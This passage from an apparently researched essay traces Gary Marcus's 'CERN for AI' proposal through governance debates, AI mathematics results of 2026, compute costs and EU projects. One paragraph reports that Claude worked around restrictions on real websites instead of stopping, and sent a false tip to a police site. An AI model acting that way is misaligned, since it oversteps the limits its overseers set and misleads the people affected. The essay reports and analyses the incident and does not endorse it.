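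That list does not include a joint laboratory. VentureBeat reported that the statement called for companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That would leave much of the research inside the companies whose record Marcus considered poor.

Critics of the licensing proposal warned that it would favour large companies, which can bear the regulatory burden. According to TIME, Bengio called this a "completely false argument". He had a point, since the licences were for exceptionally capable future models, which small companies were unlikely to build. Marcus supported licensing but was more nervous about it. In one of his IMF slides, he described as "the nightmare" regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

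### Whether one body could do both jobs

Ho and colleagues separated the two functions that Marcus had combined. Their AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, would need leading researchers, engineers, a lot of computing power and access to advanced models, which it would have to negotiate with AI companies. Their Advanced AI Governance Organization would need authority, since it would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from asking states to report on themselves to inspecting large data centres.

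Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested where that authority might come from. They proposed that an international body certify jurisdictions, modelled on ICAO's approach to aviation. States could then refuse AI products from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting specialised hardware to them. This reasonably answers Durbin's question, but it concerns only the agency.

One body could do both jobs up to a point. Inspectors need to know what to test for, and the IAEA runs laboratories that analyse the samples its inspectors collect. But those laboratories exist to support inspections, not to do the kind of research CERN does. Companies would also be less willing to open their models to researchers at a large laboratory inside an AI agency if the same agency could take away their licences.

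The two functions also need different members. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to start a safety laboratory with some companies and civil society groups, and those members would be enough to begin work. A rule-setting agency needs the countries with leading developers to join, or its rules won't cover the most important systems. A combined body might have to wait years for those countries to join before it hired any researchers. When Ho and colleagues discussed mergers, they paired the laboratory with a body that assesses scientific evidence or one that provides access to frontier AI, not with the rule-setting organisation. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick also expected several institutions to share the work.

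### Four kinds of CERN for AI

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several different institutions. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four:

- a shared supply of computing power for any large AI research project;
- a laboratory that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time;
- a laboratory that applies AI to public goods such as medicine and clean energy;
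- a laboratory that studies how to understand and control AI systems.

Marcus's 2017 proposal belongs mostly in the public goods category because it focused on medicine, though he also wanted to reach strong AI, which is a frontier goal. The 2023 laboratory is clearly for safety research. He never asked for shared computing for its own sake. The International Agency for AI fits none of the four categories, since none of them covers writing rules.

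The usual argument for sharing costs does not apply equally to all four categories. Sastry and colleagues argued that frontier models were becoming so expensive to train that countries might pool their money, as they had for particle accelerators. This answers Russell's 2017 objection that AI needed no giant machine. But a safety laboratory can do some of its work without one. Ho and colleagues pointed out that researchers can run many tests through the same remote access that paying customers use, and can study a model's inner workings on older versions. For this work, the laboratory might need the companies' permission more than a giant machine.

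### Objections and replies

Senator Lindsey Graham told Altman that a world organisation would never quite get AI right unless it did something about China. A reader of Marcus's October essay predicted an agency "led by the USA with veto power" that would shut out the Chinese, Russians and Iranians.

Sastry and colleagues reply that rivals have managed this before. CERN had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, and China, Russia and the United States all help fund ITER. They suggest that governments could raise their contributions step by step, each watching what the others do. The more a country puts into the shared project, the less likely it is to be hiding another of the same size. The scheme works only if the project is enormously expensive, so it suits a laboratory that trains frontier models much better than one that studies safety. A simpler reply for safety research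 is that a country often gains when its rival's AI becomes more reliable.

The veto is a harder problem. Great powers might not join an agency unless they had a veto, but they could then use it to block any inspection they disliked. Sastry and colleagues admit that nobody has agreed on how to govern a CERN for AI. The problem would probably be manageable for a laboratory, because losing a vote on research priorities rarely threatens a country's security. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* advises the UN to leave CERN-like research alone and concentrate on technical standards and ethics, and warns against a broad agency with no specific mandate.

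Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, asked who would represent "society at large" in the agency and who would choose them. It expected that governments wanting to control speech would cite the agency's experts on misinformation. It also rejected the comparison with the IAEA, whose members agree on measurable goals that inspectors can check, whereas countless people use generative AI for purposes that nobody can list in advance. Sastry and colleagues partly answer this last objection. Inspectors can track chips instead of users, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and come from very few suppliers. However, tracking chips would not detect misinformation, which Marcus and Reuel also wanted the agency to address.

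A safety laboratory would have trouble being as open as CERN. Ho and colleagues worried that its researchers could copy a company's model or learn how to rebuild it, which might spread dangerous technology and lead companies to refuse access. They suggested restricting membership, compartmentalizing information and reviewing research internally, while still publishing findings relevant to safety. The precautions are sensible, but a laboratory that admits only trusted countries is not the global, neutral body that Marcus described to the Senate.

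The laboratory might also speed up the technology it was supposed to make safe. Marcus wanted machines that could reason about human values and understand harm, and he still wanted to combine neural networks with symbols, as he had in 2017. A machine with these abilities might well be safer than a chatbot, but it would be much closer to strong AI. Sastry and colleagues' best reply is that a public project could stop before its next phase if a member raised a safety concern, which is harder for a company racing its competitors. They concede that centralising AI in one organisation could, in the worst case, help an oppressive government monopolise it.

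Ho and colleagues worried that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models. They suggested joint appointments, but were not sure that a separate laboratory would be the most effective way to do the research.

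## How the proposal fared as companies took the lead, 2024 to 2026

In 2017, Marcus predicted that companies would neglect deep problems that had no customers, and that those problems would go unsolved without a new kind of institution. By the end of 2026, company models had settled some of the most famous open questions in pure mathematics, a field that hardly anyone pays for.

### The theorems of 2026

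In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He guessed that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, but the model showed that it can grow faster than that. The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

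In August OpenAI solved ten more major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) picked out two of them. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. The other was in Ramsey theory. If every two of *n* points are joined by a line in one of *k* colours, three of the points must form a triangle of a single colour once *n* is large enough. OpenAI proved that the *n* required grows faster than exponentially in *k*. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see the Ramsey problem solved in his lifetime.

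OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, followed by mid-September. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, after months of work with Anthropic's Claude. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, roughly a matrix with infinitely many rows and columns, maps some smaller closed subspace, apart from zero, into itself. Claude built one that doesn't. According to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

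It is hard to call a field stuck when it finds a proof that had eluded mathematicians for decades. Marcus's 2017 claim was subtler, since he allowed that results would keep arriving but said they came from the wrong class of models. But he also said those models were making little progress on reasoning, and finding such a proof is reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word. Gowers did see limits. He argued in August that if language models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they were fast enough that they would already have produced many more results, though he expected this assessment to become outdated quickly.

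The claim about neglect also held up poorly, though part of it survives. Companies took on these problems even though a theorem brings in no direct revenue, presumably because a famous one is good advertising for a model. But that motive covers only some of what mathematicians need. In September the Montreal mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, complained that competition rewards speed and spectacle, while mathematicians also need careful exposition, proper credit and time to absorb a proof's ideas. His example was Julia Stadlmann, who worked for two years on the first improvement in more than a decade to the record on gaps between primes, only for AI-assisted efforts to beat her result within days.

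Terence Tao, who hosted the post on his blog, worried about how this affects openness. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a huge AI effort to solve it. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

Marcus's worry about ownership has held up better. OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes result as significantly more capable than the best one it sold, so outside mathematicians could not have paid to use it. But anyone can download some of the strong Chinese models, which is not what Marcus expected in 2017.

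### Code, proof checkers and the hybrid view

Marcus held to his position, arguing in a February 2025 essay in Fortune (2025) that pure scaling, or adding ever more data and computing power, might be hitting a wall. He cited, among others, the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said three months earlier that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Later that year Marcus told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. In his predictions for 2026, he ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. By his own count, sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 had come true.

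Marcus's main defence has been that the systems that succeeded were not pure neural networks. Some of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked in spring 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described a 3,167-line component full of nested if-then rules, with 486 branch points, and called it classical symbolic AI. He wrote that Anthropic had gone "exactly where I have said for 25 years that the field needed to go". He saw this as vindicating the first of the four steps he had set out in 2020.

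Nearly all software contains if-then rules, so their presence is a low bar for calling a system neurosymbolic. Marcus also wrote that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, but he offered no comparison that could separate the two. That would require testing a weaker network with the same rules and the same network with simpler rules, then comparing how much performance fell. GPT-2 would presumably write nothing useful even with Anthropic's rules.

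His academic writing is more careful. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes the approach as a "broad church" that covers almost any combination of neural networks with explicit reasoning. A footnote leaves open whether giving a network a Python interpreter counts in quite the same way as giving it a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If an interpreter counts fully, then most current AI agents are hybrids and Marcus was right about nearly everything that followed, but the prediction is also so broad that it would be hard to get wrong.

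Mathematics gives Marcus a better case. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. They also used mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds, if not thousands, of people had written out for Lean over several years. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stressed both. Mathlib is close to the store of abstract knowledge that he asked for in 2020, and it worked where CYC had disappointed. This counts against Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which Sutton has repeated since. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

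But Marcus had made two predictions, and Lean supports only one of them. He expected reliable systems to combine networks with symbolic programs, and in mathematics they now do. He also doubted that networks trained on examples would learn to handle variables and abstract rules. Lean can reject a bad proof and fill in routine steps, but in these systems a neural network does much of the work of coming up with ideas and writing them in a formal language full of variables. The small networks of 1997 could not learn to copy odd numbers after training on even ones, while a current model can write a one-line program that returns any number it receives. Marcus could fairly reply that the program is symbolic, but a network wrote it and learned how to from examples. The networks went a good deal further than he expected, even if they needed tools of the kind he recommended.

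It is less clear whether any of this extends beyond mathematics. Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a special-purpose feat that led to little else. He pointed out that formal checking is easy in mathematics but difficult in biology or business. He also noted that the proof ran to 250,000 pages, had yielded no new techniques so far as he knew, and depended on a brilliant human collaborator. These last few points soon became less persuasive, since the invariant subspace paper ten days later was five pages long and a model found its argument. The comparison with Deep Blue is also fairly weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also powers the programming agent that Marcus had called the biggest advance since the language model.

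He had a stronger case in October, when OpenAI released another large batch of results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that the company had disclosed nothing about the system's design, training or failure rate. Outsiders could not tell whether the system had produced whole proofs in one go or gone back and forth with Lean. He wrote that it might be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with no generality. A public laboratory that published its methods could have answered the question, so his complaint is a better argument for the 2017 proposal than most of those he gave at the time.

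### The price of the machine

Frontier AI research now needs giant machines, so Stuart Russell's objection in Geneva that AI needed none no longer holds. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026". All of CERN draws about 200 megawatts at its peak.

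This turns Russell's reasoning into an argument for pooling public money, but it gives less support to Marcus's own version, a collaboration that would bring people together but have little equipment. Such a laboratory could still do useful work in 2026, but it could not train a frontier model and could study the strongest ones only with their owners' permission.

A public AI laboratory would face two difficulties that CERN never had. It would start behind several companies that already own the computers it would need, whereas no company was building bigger accelerators than CERN's. Governments would also have to keep paying for new chips, because AI chips fall behind within a few years, while CERN has used its main accelerator since 2008. The $7 billion that Marcus imagined in 2017 might have been enough to start a laboratory, but it would not have kept one at the frontier for long.

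Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, favours a CERN for AI but gave the idea a low "policy readiness level" in his post *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wrote that nobody had produced a detailed plan that dealt with feasibility and with the incentives of companies and states, and he doesn't think money is the main obstacle. Marcus had not produced such a plan either in nine years of advocating the idea.

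### Safety work inside the companies

Marcus based his 2023 case on the claim that companies' safety work was falling short, and he has since put it more strongly. In December 2025 he told an audience that the problem with language models is that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). In September 2026, amid growing concern about companies losing control of their models, he said that self-regulation was "not enough", according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

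Anthropic soon provided some evidence in Marcus's favor. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026).

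This is close to what Marcus had in mind in 2023 when he wrote that no system could reliably anticipate the harm its output might cause. Anthropic also looked for its own failures, published them and restricted its own work by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It judged the impact to be minimal. But outsiders learned of the false tip only when Anthropic found it and chose to report it. Compulsory incident reporting and outside inspection would fix that more directly than a laboratory would, so the episode supports the agency half of Marcus's 2023 proposal more than the CERN half.

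A less prominent announcement also supports the case for the laboratory. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had hoped to explain them fully. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team would turn to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. The decision also followed real progress. The team can now translate some of a model's internal activity into text, using a method that did not exist in 2017. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

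Even so, it follows from Marcus's argument from neglect that a company would set aside slow, uncertain research for work that would be useful sooner. A public laboratory could take up that research, but it might fail too, since Anthropic's team changed course partly because the problem was so hard. It would also need access to the companies' models and, as Chatham House points out, to their training data. Leading companies have voluntarily promised some researchers access, but it remains unclear how much those promises are worth.

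### What governments built under the name

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy invited Marcus to a debate on a CERN for AI in July 2025. Its announcement names two projects that relied on the CERN analogy, the European Union's InvestAI and the Swiss-launched ICAIN, but does not say that Marcus inspired either one.

InvestAI, which the EU launched in February 2025, aims to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. Its most CERN-like part is a plan for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. By September 2026 the EU had opened a call for up to seven of them, with up to €10 billion of public money and an expected €20 billion or more on top, or a little over €4 billion per site. The combined funding is more than the $7 billion Marcus imagined in total, but it would pay for computing centres for European companies and researchers, whereas Marcus wanted a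 single global body with its own scientific mission.

Supporters of a European CERN for AI were open about how it differed from Marcus's proposal. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued that it would let Europe build its own frontier models, support a market of start-ups and defend against cyberattacks, as well as make AI safer. In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen gave members of her new European Commission the task of creating it. Reddel and Pataki responded that year in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, calling the idea "a concept in search of detailed recommendations". They thought earlier proposals had focused too narrowly on science and academia, where Marcus had started.

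The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is closer to Marcus's idea, since it is international and treats AI as a public good. Switzerland launched it in 2024 to let researchers who lack computing power, particularly in poorer countries, use existing supercomputers for projects of public benefit. But it is a network for sharing computers and doesn't employ a large team to work together on problems too complex for anyone else.

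CLAIRE, the European confederation of laboratories, was still calling for its own CERN for AI and said the idea had been in its programme since 2018. It includes Marcus's op-ed in a long list of links on the subject but does not name him as the source of the idea. The list also includes a 2023 letter to the *Financial Times* headlined "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric — don't be fooled".

### A CERN because the models work

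Koukoulopoulos's plan comes closer to a public research institution. Marcus wanted a CERN because deep learning was not good enough, whereas Koukoulopoulos wants one because the companies' systems have become so good that scientists cannot do without them. Governments would fund frontier AI for academic research. Every researcher would have free basic access, and those with bigger projects would apply for large amounts of computing power and teams of AI agents, much as physicists apply for time on a shared instrument.

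Two of his reasons concern incentives and unequal access. The other two concern confidentiality, because some research uses sensitive or classified data and unpublished ideas are also sensitive. A mathematician who enters half a proof into a company's system needs to know that the company's next model won't complete it first. Disputes of this kind followed both the Navier–Stokes result and the non-sofic group, and Koukoulopoulos argues that even the possibility of such reuse damages trust.

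A public system with strict rules could solve the confidentiality problem. Unequal access is harder to solve. Koukoulopoulos concedes that public AI cannot stop companies from pursuing results with stronger private models. A public system would have to keep pace with those companies to offer a powerful alternative. He suggests that the EU and Canada begin together, and points to the gigafactories and to the C$2 billion that Canada has committed to AI computing over five years. That money already has other purposes, and his proposal is so far one mathematician's blog post. When he introduces the comparison with CERN, he mentions the European Commission's use of it but not Marcus's.

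### Marcus in 2026

Marcus still advocates the idea. In a post on 20 July 2026, he argued that China had nearly caught up and that the US was, in the words of its title as given by TechFeed, "not going to 'win' the AI war". The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a model anyone could download, which he considered roughly equal to the best American ones. According to *美AI学者喊话特朗普：跟中国合作吧，早说美国赢不了* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), he discussed seven policies that the Trump administration might adopt, including bailing out the large AI companies, nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic, and banning Chinese models. He rejected most of them. His favourite was a CERN for AI that would include China, work on medicine and science, and share its results with the world.

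This is much closer to the 2017 proposal than to the safety laboratory of 2023. Marcus now dates the idea to 2016, but according to the author note under his October 2023 essay, he first proposed it in 2017.

The new argument has some force, because each country gives up less by cooperating if neither can win a lasting lead. But Kimi K3 also weakens the case, since a Chinese company was already giving away a product that Marcus thought would need a public institution. A finished model is less than a laboratory's methods and data, but it is much more than he expected from companies in 2017.

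China's government had been talking in similar terms. Three days before Marcus's post, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's report *美學者認了！陸人工智慧追平美國 喊話川普：別打AI戰、跟北京合作* (2026). Marcus suggested that a deal with China might win Trump a Nobel Peace Prize. Trump met technology executives on 29 September and said the United States must not lose its lead over China, PBS News reported.
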